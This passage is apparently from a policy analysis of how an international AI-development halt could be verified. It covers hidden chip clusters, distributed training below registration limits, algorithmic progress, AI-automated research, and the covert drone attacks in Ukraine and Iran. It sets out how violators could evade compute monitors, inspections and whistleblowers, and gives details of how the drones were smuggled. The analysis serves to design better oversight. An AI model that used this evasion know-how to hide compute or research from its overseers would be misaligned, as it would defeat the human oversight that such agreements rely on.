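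Building the cluster would be much more conspicuous. It would require the same skill in making pressure-resistant hulls as full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build, and monitors can watch the shipyards by satellite. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay suitable power cables. Monitors can follow these ships by their radio transponders and use radar satellites to notice when a transponder is switched off. But if the builders finished before the agreement began, monitors would have had little reason to record any of this.

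The cluster would also need frequent repairs. Meta's training run for Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rose in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour. On land, a technician can often fix the problem by cleaning or reseating a cable. Underwater, the operator would need many spare parts and connections already in place, or would have to keep raising capsules to the surface, where satellites could see the ships.

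Teague and colleagues conclude that a government would find it easier to hide a data centre in a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where staff can reach the machines and deliveries look normal. Monitors with a limited budget would do better to spend most of it searching on land.

### What a hidden cluster could train

An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training runs might use 40% of that on average, or 4 × 10^14. At that rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would take about three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft allows, and about eight years to reach 10^27. With 500,000 chips, the top of the MIRI researcher's guess, reaching 10^27 would take about 58 days.

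| H100-equivalents | Power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9½ months | 790 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100–200 MW | 7 hours | 9½ months |
| 500,000 | 500–1,000 MW | 1½ hours | 58 days |

Proposed limits differ widely. Koopmanschap and Barten found four proposals with specific limits, of which MIRI's is the strictest. Another bans training above 10^25 FLOP, which 10,000 chips would reach in 29 days. The other two, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, set the limit at 10^27 FLOP.

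A cluster small enough to escape the satellite program would need at least eight years to exceed a limit of 10^27 FLOP. If the limit were 10^24 FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed it in a month, and a cluster that size could pass for a supermarket's cooling plant. MIRI's draft therefore also calls for monitoring any cluster larger than 16 H100s. Sixteen of these chips would take about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

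The stricter limit is harder to enforce, but a violator would gain much less by breaking it. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both exceed MIRI's limit, and neither gave its owner anything close to a decisive strategic advantage. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, so they set a low limit to leave a safety margin. Better algorithms will narrow that margin, because each year developers can do more with the same computing power.

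The training times also leave out much of the work. Researchers need chips for experiments and failed runs before the final one, and more chips to use the finished system. A secret project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would probably take much longer than 58 days to produce something new. But it could start from published or stolen models.

Monitors would have years to find a cluster of 10,000 chips before it could produce a decisive advantage, unless that takes much less computing. A hidden stock of 500,000 might give them only months once the chips were running. A government could hardly put all 500,000 in one place, since they would use as much power as a large power station produces. It would have to connect at least five sites of 100,000 chips, or perhaps 50 of 10,000, and each extra site would give monitors another chance to find one.

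### Three hundred false alarms

Monitors could check more buildings to find small sites, but then even a good test would produce many false alarms. An estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 MW. If monitors screened 30,000 of them with a test that wrongly flags 1% of innocent sites, they would get 300 false alarms. If one site were guilty and the test flagged it too, each flagged site would have about a one in 300 chance of being the guilty one.

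Visiting 300 sites is possible. The IAEA carried out nearly that many inspections in Iraq in the months before the 2003 war, but Iraq had no power to refuse. A government that could refuse might reasonably object to surprise visits to hundreds of banks, hospitals and military bases when almost none of them would be violating the deal.

The example also makes the monitors' task easier by assuming that the hidden cluster is on a list of known data centres. If the cluster could be at any business with a steady load of 0.1 MW, there might be two million candidates, and the same test would produce 20,000 false alarms.

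A second test would cut the number sharply if its errors were independent of the first test's. If monitors checked the 300 suspects against electricity records and again wrongly flagged only 1%, three innocent sites would remain. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power data because a building that looks ordinary may still use a surprising amount of electricity.

In practice the two tests would share some mistakes. A refrigerated warehouse has large cooling machines on the roof and uses power all night, so it would look suspicious on both. If the second test cleared only 70% of the suspects, 90 would remain. Requiring two positive results also misses more hidden data centres. If each test catches 80% of them and the misses are independent, only 64% test positive on both and end up on the final list.

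Monitors would probably do better to use the signals to rank sites. If a site had a steady electrical load, they would have reason to look more closely at photographs of it, and if a photograph looked suspicious, they would have reason to ask who supplied the building. An informant who named a town could reduce the candidates from 30,000 to a handful, and even a mediocre test would then be useful.

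### Chips wear out and people talk

People who are less worried about hidden chips often point out that the chips will eventually break. This matters a lot for small stocks. The 10,000-chip cluster needs about 79,000 chip-years to reach 10^27 FLOP. There seem to be no good public figures for how long AI chips last, but if they lasted five years on average, the cluster would provide only 50,000 chip-years, and a violator who could not replace the chips would never reach 10^27 FLOP.

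Wear would hardly affect a stock of 500,000 chips, which would need to run for only 58 days. It would also do little to chips kept switched off in a warehouse until the project's final stage, although they would fall behind newer models. If monitors can stop all new supplies, wear would therefore hinder a small secret project much more than a large one.

The other common reply is that someone involved will expose the project. If each employee independently has a 1% chance of doing so each year, the chance that at least one of 50 employees exposes it within a year is about 40%. With 500 employees, it is more than 99%.

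The Soviet record suggests that 1% may be far too high for a closed society. If the biological weapons programme had kept 25,000 staff throughout the 14½ years before Pasechnik defected, it would have had one such defector for about every 360,000 years of employment. At that rate, a project with 500 staff would have one about every 700 years on average.

AI researchers would probably be harder to keep quiet than Soviet microbiologists. They are in demand abroad, many have foreign colleagues, and others in the field would notice if a group of well-known people stopped publishing. An agreement could also offer rewards and asylum to anyone who reported a violation. But a government could choose staff it trusted and tell technicians that they were running a bank's computers. The true rate of exposure is probably between those two figures, which are very far apart.

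### "AI 2040: Plan A"

The AI Futures Project has thought more than most about how a secret AI project might unfold. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its July 2026 scenario, "AI 2040: Plan A", calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The United States and China would jointly control the chip supply, move nearly all AI chips to data centres that each country could audit, and then raise the permitted level of AI at the same pace. Plan A would only slow AI progress, not halt it as MIRI's proposal would.

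The Project's main worry about hidden chips is that China will start diverting them a year before the deal. It estimates that if both sides carried out their plans competently, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without the United States getting unambiguous evidence. In the comments on the Project's follow-up post, *Plan A*, a reader gives the middle estimate as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and a reply adds that this doesn't allow for the chance of later detection. The 1.5 million figure is three times the top of the MIRI researcher's guess, mainly because the scenario assumes that the world will have about 200 million H100-equivalents by the start of 2029. A similar percentage of today's chips would be a few hundred thousand or fewer.

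The Project still expects a secret effort to fail because it would be so slow. In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while around 100 million are used for AI research elsewhere. The follow-up post's best guess is that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would go six times slower with a tenth of the computing power. If the same held for every further tenfold cut, a project with one two-hundredth of the power would be about 60 times slower, and progress that takes two months at full scale would take it ten years. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, similarly reports on Astral Codex Ten that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

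That result depends heavily on the guess behind it. The Project gives a range of 3.5 to 8 times slower for each tenfold cut. At 3.5, the same calculation gives three years instead of ten, and at 8 it gives 20. The calculation also extrapolates far beyond the tenfold cut that the estimate was about. According to the post, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

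A violator that cannot get more chips may still be able to speed up its secret project by reading or stealing the algorithms that everyone else uses. Plan A therefore restricts work on better algorithms and lets permitted projects improve mainly by adding chips. The hidden chips then become a smaller share of all chips each year.

Growth on this scale also makes it more dangerous for a government to abandon the deal, because it could quickly turn the huge legal stock of chips to forbidden research. Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, calls this stock "dry tinder". Plan A therefore reduces the risk from a covert build-up partly by increasing the risk from a breakout. Under a halt like MIRI's, nobody else would be moving forward, so a project with 500,000 hidden chips could be the most advanced in the world. A halt that also dismantled most of the world's chips and factories would at least leave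 the violator with fewer computers and robots to use once it had a better AI.

The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay hidden and move fast enough, and concludes that such a project would not be worth trying. A reader of its blog objected that China might gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal would slow the United States. A government might also accept a 5% chance of dominating the world if it expected only sanctions if caught, though probably not if it expected war.

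Plan A also relies on both countries starting with an honest count. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the parties would still have to trust each other's initial declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring equipment. He notes that by the Project's own assessment many of the necessary systems do not yet exist, and that some of the core work is behind schedule or has not started. Small errors in the first count would matter. If the world had 200 million H100-equivalents, a 1% error would be two million, more than the Project's middle estimate of the total China could hide.

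## AI development with fewer or scattered chips

Developers can now train one AI system on chips in many different places, so a government hiding AI chips wouldn't have to keep them all in one building. Every year developers also find ways to get the same result with less computing, so the government would need to hide fewer chips. Both trends would make it harder to catch, and MIRI counts them among the core challenges for verification.

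### Training spread over many sites

To train an AI system, developers run a program that adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters, until the system predicts its training data well. They divide the data among thousands of chips. Each chip calculates adjustments from its share, and the chips pool their results after every step. Pooling requires connections thousands of times faster than a household internet line, so developers normally put the chips in one building. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, this way over household connections would take 5,000 years.

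In distributed training, the chips exchange data much less often. Google researchers showed in 2023 that separate sites can each train their own copy of a model for up to 500 steps before averaging their changes, with a small loss of quality. The sites can also compress what they send. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work, and the waste grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI estimates that using eight sites instead of one wastes about a third of the computing. It extrapolates that 10,000 sites would need six times as much computing as a single data centre.

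MIRI's draft agreement requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, and it treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. A network of smaller unregistered sites would therefore break the rules, but inspectors would have to find the sites and show that they were connected. MIRI acknowledges in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that this left "a sort of loophole". Three sites just under the limit could together reach 10^24 FLOP, the most the draft allows, in about two years, instead of the five that one site would need.

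Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated larger networks for MIRI. Every site stays below 16 H100s, has an ordinary internet connection and runs for up to two years. Under these assumptions, passing MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would take less than $2 million of hardware. Passing 10^25, above which the European Union requires safety evaluations, would take about $31 million, and passing 10^26, the threshold in California's AI transparency law, about $3.8 billion.

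A network can exceed a limit without producing a very good model. Each site can hold only a fairly small model, so the $3.8 billion network would keep training it long after the gains had shrunk. The result would be no better than a well-designed model trained in one data centre with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4, released in 2023. The figures for large networks are also uncertain, because Rahman estimated the efficiency losses from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and extrapolated to up to 250 times as many.

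### The memory limit and other ways to expose a network

In April 2026 MIRI revised its draft to also require registration of any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of this memory for their speed, so without the new rule a site could stay under the computing limit and still hold a much larger model than 16 H100s can.

By Rahman's estimate, the new limit would shrink the largest model that fits on an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A violator would have to settle for a smaller model or split each copy between sites, which slows training. Getting an equally good model would take about five times as many sites. MIRI first said the cost would nearly double, but Rahman's full paper, published a month later, puts the increase at about 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. The limit hinders much smaller or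 larger runs less. In Rahman's results, the cheapest networks for 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP already comply with it.

More sites mean more purchases, more technicians and more people who might talk. MIRI expects a secret network to need tens of thousands of sites and thinks someone would be bound to report it. Rahman's estimates are much lower, from a handful of sites at 10^24 FLOP to nearly five thousand at 10^26. A few trusted technicians could maintain a handful of sites, so MIRI's argument is weakest at 10^24 FLOP, the limit set in its draft.

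Rahman rated how well several measures would work against a private group and against a state.

| Measure | Against a private group | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips that report their location | High | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low |

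Monitoring internet traffic works poorly because most of it is encrypted and each site would send less data than an average American household connection can carry. Capping everyone's internet speed would hinder a private group, but it would also burden everyone else, so Rahman advises against it.

A register would work best if monitors could verify where each chip was. A chip would answer coded signals from known servers, and the delay would show roughly how far away it was. If thousands of chips stopped answering, monitors would know that something was wrong. But existing chips do not do this, and many cannot be modified to do it. Inspectors who found one site might find evidence there of the others. Since newer training methods keep working when some sites drop out, Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites at once.

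No measure in the table rates above medium against a state. Rahman expects the measures to work much better together, which is plausible, but does not estimate their combined chance of detecting a network. That chance would depend partly on how long the network had to run. With a 5% chance of discovery each month, a network would stay hidden for two years about 29% of the time, and for six months about 74% of the time. But to do the same work in six months, it would need about four times as many chips, and monitors would have more sites to find.

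### How well distributed training works now

Distributed training is now used outside the laboratory, though public runs are still small. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes the largest collaborative run as of March, in which participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet and compressed their updates more than 146-fold. According to Rahman, the run used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of MIRI's limit, and the model matched the quality of Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B.

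In July, *Agora* (2026) reported a training run on mostly consumer graphics cards. About 330 machines, which joined and left throughout, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters in 40 days. That works out to about 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP, enough to require monitoring under MIRI's draft. Yet a register of specialised AI chips would probably leave out most of those cards. MIRI thinks a violator who bought gaming cards in bulk would be easy to detect, but someone borrowing cards that people already own might be harder to notice.

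Epoch AI found in December 2025 that the largest distributed training runs used about 1,000 times less computing power than the largest ordinary ones. Distributed runs were growing 20-fold a year and ordinary ones fivefold, so distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubted that this would happen so soon, because volunteer networks would struggle to collect enough chips, but governments may already have them. Under a halt, ordinary runs would also stop growing, so distributed runs could catch up sooner. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps scaling up, monitors could within a decade lose the ability to spot the largest training runs.

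A government that can hide 10,000 chips in one building has little reason to scatter them over hundreds of tiny sites, because larger sites waste less computing work. Rahman cites an earlier study that judged it feasible to train one model across 23 large data centres linked by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable. Distributed training would therefore help a state mainly by letting it use several medium-sized buildings instead of one enormous one. The limit of 16 H100s is more useful against companies and private groups than against governments.

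### Algorithms can be developed on few chips

Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a violator needs, and they are much harder to monitor than chips. A new training method may be a few pages of code that a researcher can remember.

Monitors might still catch the research if its experiments needed a lot of chips. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much computing such research has needed in the past. The paper covers 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. For each innovation, Barnett worked out how much computing was used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

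About half of the 36 innovations could have been made with no more than eight H100s. MIRI concludes from the same data that about two-thirds needed less computing power than 16 H100s, and that about two-thirds used less than 10^22 FLOP. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, used one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 could repeat them in little more than a day. Nine of the innovations took almost no computing in total because they were more efficient ways of doing the same arithmetic and could be checked without training a whole model, though some of the nine needed many chips for a short time.

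Most of the study's gaps lead it to understate how much compute research needs. Barnett could count only published experiments, which leaves out failed ones and many later tests on larger models. The study also omits secret methods at companies such as OpenAI and Google, and everything developers do after pretraining. It gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the transformer. On the other hand, the researchers it covers had plenty of chips, and people with fewer would have used them more carefully.

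Experiments are also getting larger. Among innovations that needed significant computing, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the typical innovation would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s, and a limit of 16 H100s would block much more research than it would have in the past.

Better data can also reduce the need for chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of methods and datasets published each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. The gain from data may be smaller in large models, which have room to learn from low-quality text too. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that much of what people call algorithmic progress may be better data. A carefully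 filtered dataset can be stored on ordinary disks, so monitors would find it no easier to spot than new code.

### How a fixed limit loses force

A limit on FLOP restricts how much computing a developer uses, but the other states fear the resulting AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls two- to sixfold each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, each about three- or fourfold.

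The table shows how much computing would have been needed at the start of the limit to get the same result as a 10^24 FLOP run in later years. The slowest rate, 1.5-fold, is Rahman's assumption for progress that continues despite a ban on research.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.5 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 7.6 × 10^24 |
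| 2-fold | 2 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^26 |
| 6-fold | 6 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 took an estimated 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. With threefold annual progress, a developer could match that within the legal limit in less than four years. With 1.5-fold annual progress, it would take about ten.

A hidden cluster would benefit in the same way. After two years of threefold progress a year, 10,000 H100s would need less than eleven months, instead of eight years, to match what 10^27 FLOP achieves today. That might be too little time for the other states to find the cluster and respond.

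Algorithmic progress may be much faster than threefold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, based on the models that reached each level with the least computing. Unlike most estimates, this includes improvements made after pretraining. But it measures how quickly developers can match existing performance, perhaps partly by imitating stronger models, and a secret project trying to overtake everyone would have no stronger models to imitate.

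Progress may also be slower for anyone with few chips. Earlier research estimated that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small models. Most of the remaining improvement seems to come from methods that help more with more computing power.

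The parties could lower the limits as algorithms improve, and Scher and colleagues allow for such changes. They also concede that models trained at the limit they propose may be much more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. But lowering the limits cannot work for long. The registration limit is 16 H100s. If the parties cut it to a third each year, it would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and inspectors would have to track individual workstations.

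### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's draft therefore bans not only large training runs but also research that would make AI more capable or efficient, or help people defeat the monitoring. MIRI admits that it does not yet have a precise definition of the banned research. Separating it from permitted work will be hard, since a company trying to reduce the cost of its chatbot may discover something that also makes training cheaper.

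MIRI suggests several ways to check that the research has stopped. The United States and China could put auditors inside companies that used to do this research. If OpenAI promised to limit itself to building products from existing models, auditors with enough access could check that it kept that promise. The American government already keeps two inspectors at every nuclear power station. But auditors can watch only organisations they know about, and Iraq evaded a similar arrangement by working in undeclared buildings near the declared ones.

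Monitors could also track the most important researchers. The leading companies have about 5,000 technical staff, but MIRI guesses in its post that progress would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 stopped working on frontier AI. If computing needs now fall threefold a year, they would then fall about 1.4-fold a year, and a limit on computing power would stay effective for about three times as long. MIRI calls these uncertain gut estimates. Checking on 500 people is manageable, though in China the government would control access to its own researchers and might itself be cheating.

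The draft would also limit the methods that developers can use on monitored chips. Anyone planning a training run above 10^22 FLOP would have to give inspectors the code, which a program would probably compare with a list of approved methods. The list would at first include all the major known methods, and an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research.

### When AI does the research

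MIRI designed these checks for a world in which people do most AI research, and says in its post that verification would be harder if that changed. That is changing quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code for running finished models. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

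Progress in pretraining has also sped up. OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models, which measures the size of their errors in predicting text they have not seen, in this case the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

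In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of human research and a lot of unused computing power all at once. If so, the resulting jump in capability is weak evidence about automated research, but it shows how a violator could use a stock of ideas. A government could collect better methods for years while keeping to every limit on training, and then use them all in one training run. Monitors would have a harder time finding those methods than a warehouse of chips.

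Anthropic has a similar concern about a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, to use pretraining loss to set shared safety standards. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic pointed out that companies could spend the time under such a limit finding better ways to train. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by trial and error. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not reflect this stage. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

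Automated research could weaken two of the proposed checks. Tracking 500 people would achieve much less if a secret project could use AI agents instead of them. The project would also need fewer staff, so it would have fewer potential informants. If each person had a 1% chance of exposing it in a year, the chance that at least one of ten people would do so is only about 10%.

Auditing known companies might be easier in one respect, because an AI agent's instructions and experiments leave records, unlike a scientist's private thoughts. Auditors would probably need AI to help them read all those records, and they would still see nothing at a hidden site.

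The list of approved methods would hold up best, because inspectors who saw an unapproved method in a large training run could stop the run whether a person or an AI had invented the method. But MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, and a legal model could help design a forbidden method in what looked like an ordinary programming conversation. To prevent this, monitors would have to check what people asked the models to do. A violator could also download a published model and run it on hidden chips, where monitors couldn't see the conversations.

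Automating research makes it more visible in one way, because the AI agents doing it run on chips. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day. A secret project would have to divide its chips between these agents and their experiments, and with only a few hundred chips, it could not do much of either.

### Whether new methods need large tests

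A method that works in a small experiment may fail in a large training run, so researchers have to test it on many chips before they can rely on it. MIRI argues that this would slow a secret project, because inspectors would notice any unapproved method in a test above 10^22 FLOP on monitored chips. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this argument, because small experiments are a poor way to find the most valuable methods if those methods show most of their benefit at large scale.

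Patel and Han think model research has mattered mainly because it made very large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become impractically slow. A project that had only trained small models would meet many of these problems for the first time in its final run.

The need for large tests protects an agreement less when the hidden stock of chips is larger, because a violator can run tests on its own chips. A project with 100 H100s could run about one test of 10^24 FLOP a year, and a project with 10,000 could run more than 100. The need for such tests would therefore severely limit a project with a few hundred chips but only slow one with 10,000, and monitors might not be able to rule out a cluster of that size.

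Some improvements do not need large tests, such as a faster way of doing the same arithmetic, which gives the same answer at any scale. Patel and Han also report a suggestion by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, that automated researchers could find many improvements in data by training models on different datasets and comparing the results. If so, progress on data could speed up considerably once AI does this work.

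### A supervised project to estimate what a hidden one could do

If everyone who obeyed the agreement stopped doing frontier research, the authorities would gradually lose track of what a secret project could achieve. They would not know whether a project with 10,000 hidden chips was one year or ten from a decisive advantage. MIRI's post discusses a possible remedy, in which the authorities run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they think a violator could have. They would use its progress to estimate how long a violator would need to gain a decisive advantage, and could tighten the limits if that time was getting short.

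MIRI does not take a firm position. Its post compares the idea to companies hiring people to attack their own computer systems, but also worries that the good guys might "chase a ghost off of a cliff". If the project succeeded, it would have built what the agreement was meant to prevent. MIRI wants a halt because it thinks nobody can yet control superintelligence, and supervision by two governments would not solve that problem.

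The project would also create new secrets to steal. The United States and China would both want their own scientists in it, and each country would learn methods that it could use in a covert programme at home. Even if the project were perfectly secure, its results might be misleading. MIRI's highest guess for the number of unmonitored chips is 50 times its lowest, and a project using the lowest number would reveal little about what a violator with the highest number could do. The project might also miss an idea that the violator had found.

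A small team could avoid some of these dangers by trying each year to reproduce an existing model, such as GPT-4, with as little computing as possible. This would show how quickly a fixed FLOP limit was becoming less effective, without producing an AI more capable than existing ones. The team would still discover more efficient methods, which the authorities would have to keep secret because a violator could use them to build a model more capable than GPT-4. Simulators like Rahman's avoid that risk, but they can only extrapolate from published methods.

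## Drones and other new weapons that could be stored in secret

A government that built an advanced AI system in secret would still need a way to turn it into power over other countries. It could use the system to design new weapons, then build and store them in secret too. Two attacks in June 2025 are the best recent evidence of how well hidden weapons can work. On 1 June Ukraine struck Russian air bases with drones that its agents had assembled inside Russia, and on 13 June Israel began its attack on Iran partly with drones launched from inside Iran. Neither country was violating a treaty, because none limits such drones, and neither attack was decisive.

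### Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases

Ukraine's security service, the SBU, spent more than 18 months preparing the attack it called Spider Web. According to *How Ukraine's Operation "Spider's Web" Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, Ukrainian agents smuggled about 150 small drones and 300 explosive charges into Russia. They hid the drones under the roofs of wooden cabins and hired Russian drivers to truck the cabins to places near five air bases. The SBU then opened the roofs by remote control, and 117 drones took off. Most of the other 33 were probably on a truck that caught fire on its way to a target in the Far East, killing the driver.

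The drones cost $600 to $1,000 each and contained webcams, hobbyist computers and free autopilot software. Pilots outside Russia controlled them through Russia's mobile phone network. The trucks were parked so close to the bases that air defences had almost no time to react.

Ukraine and Russia gave very different accounts of the damage. Vasyl Maliuk, head of the Security Service of Ukraine, said the drones had hit 41 aircraft, including 34% of the cruise-missile carriers at Russia's main airfields, according to the agency's *SSU carries out historic special operation in russia's rear*. Russia's defence ministry admitted only that several aircraft had caught fire at two bases. A deputy foreign minister later said the aircraft were damaged, not destroyed, and that Russia would repair them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Repair Damaged Bombers, Deputy Foreign Minister Says* (2025).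 American officials thought the drones had hit up to 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten.

Independent counts are closer to the American one. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) compared videos of the attack with satellite images and concluded that it had destroyed 12 aircraft, damaged two and possibly damaged eight more. Eleven of the 12 were bombers, including seven Tu-95s, which can carry nuclear weapons to other continents. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counted 15 destroyed aircraft in satellite images and up to 23 in drone footage. Almost a year later, *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) listed the same 11 bombers as Janes. By that count, Ukraine destroyed about one aircraft for every ten drones it launched, although the aircraft were parked in the open.

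### Why nobody in Russia noticed

The SBU ran the operation through a logistics company in Chelyabinsk, near the local office of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Ukrainian couple in charge had Russian passports and had lived in Russia for years. UNITED24 Media's *Mysterious Ukrainian Couple Behind SBU's Operation Spiderweb* reports that when they returned from being vetted in Ukraine, the FSB questioned them for three hours and let them go. They then assembled the drones and cabins in about a week. Maliuk said in NV's *Bribing Russian customs officials enabled Ukraine's Operation Cobweb* (2025) that bribes had helped get the parts through customs.

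The drivers did not know what they were carrying. In Mediazona's *Caught in the web* (2025), one driver's wife said his travel documents were in order and the job had seemed ordinary. A colleague of two of the drivers said such cabins were always sealed and that he would have hauled one himself without question.

One driver did find the drones when the roof of his cabin shifted about 300 km into a 3,200 km journey, but he had no reason to call the police. He phoned his employer, who told him the cabins were for hunters and the drones were for watching animals. Forces News' *Op Spiderweb*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, says the explosives were not visible, so he believed the story and had the roof repaired.

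This suggests that inspectors would struggle to find hidden drones. Russia learned of the operation only when the roofs opened, even though it was at war, its police could search any warehouse, and the FSB had questioned the organisers. Inspectors under a treaty would have fewer powers. However, Russia was not looking for drones in hunting cabins. The case is also famous because it succeeded, and the FSB may have stopped other smuggling attempts without announcing them.

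### Israel's drones in Iran

Israel's intelligence agency, Mossad, reportedly smuggled parts for hundreds of small drones into Iran by suitcase, truck and shipping container. *Israel's Mossad Smuggled Drone Parts Ahead of 'Operation Rising Lion'* (2025), from the American think tank FDD, says this took months. JNS's *How the Mossad contrived to attack Iran from within*, which draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, describes an effort lasting several years. An Israeli official quoted in Ynetnews' *Mossad planted kamikaze drone base near Iranian capital, major covert strike reveals* said agents had also set up a drone base near Tehran and smuggled in vehicles carrying other weapons.

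The drones attacked missile launchers while weapons fired from the vehicles disabled air defences, which made it safer for Israeli jets to fly over Iran. Most of these details come from Israeli officials or unnamed sources, who had an interest in making Mossad look formidable. Even by their account, the hidden weapons supported Israel's air force, which was not secret.

The hidden drones relied on surprise in both attacks, and surprise is hard to repeat. Russia has since moved its bombers, and satellite images show most of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka, the base that the burned truck never reached. A weapon that could win a war on its first day would need surprise only once, but these drones were far from able to do that.

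### What inspectors would have to count

If states agreed to limit military drones, a stock the size of the one Ukraine hid in Russia, 150 drones, would be too small to show up in rounded production figures. Russia and Ukraine each make millions of unmanned machines a year, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study by a former Army aviation officer. A country that makes a million a year makes 150 in about 80 minutes.

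Inspectors would also have trouble deciding which factories to watch. Two people in a rented warehouse could assemble these drones from mostly civilian parts, so a drone workshop could be less conspicuous than Iraq's plant at Tarmiya. A company that makes drones for farmers or film crews could presumably start making military ones without much new equipment. As with the Soviet Union's reserve plants for biological weapons, the ability to produce weapons quickly could replace a hidden stockpile. A limit on military drones would also favour whichever side had the larger civilian industry. Steckler says that the United States would need alternatives to Chinese components to mass-produce autonomous drones, and that these alternatives do not yet exist.

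Explosives may be easier to monitor than drones because they have fewer civilian uses, but the amount needed for a drone attack may be too small to notice. Each drone in the Spider Web attack carried 1.6 kg of a special mixture that the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) developed for it, according to the SBU's *'Spider Web' is the result of a unique symbiosis*. All 150 drones would have needed 240 kg, which is very little for an army that fires thousands of shells a day.

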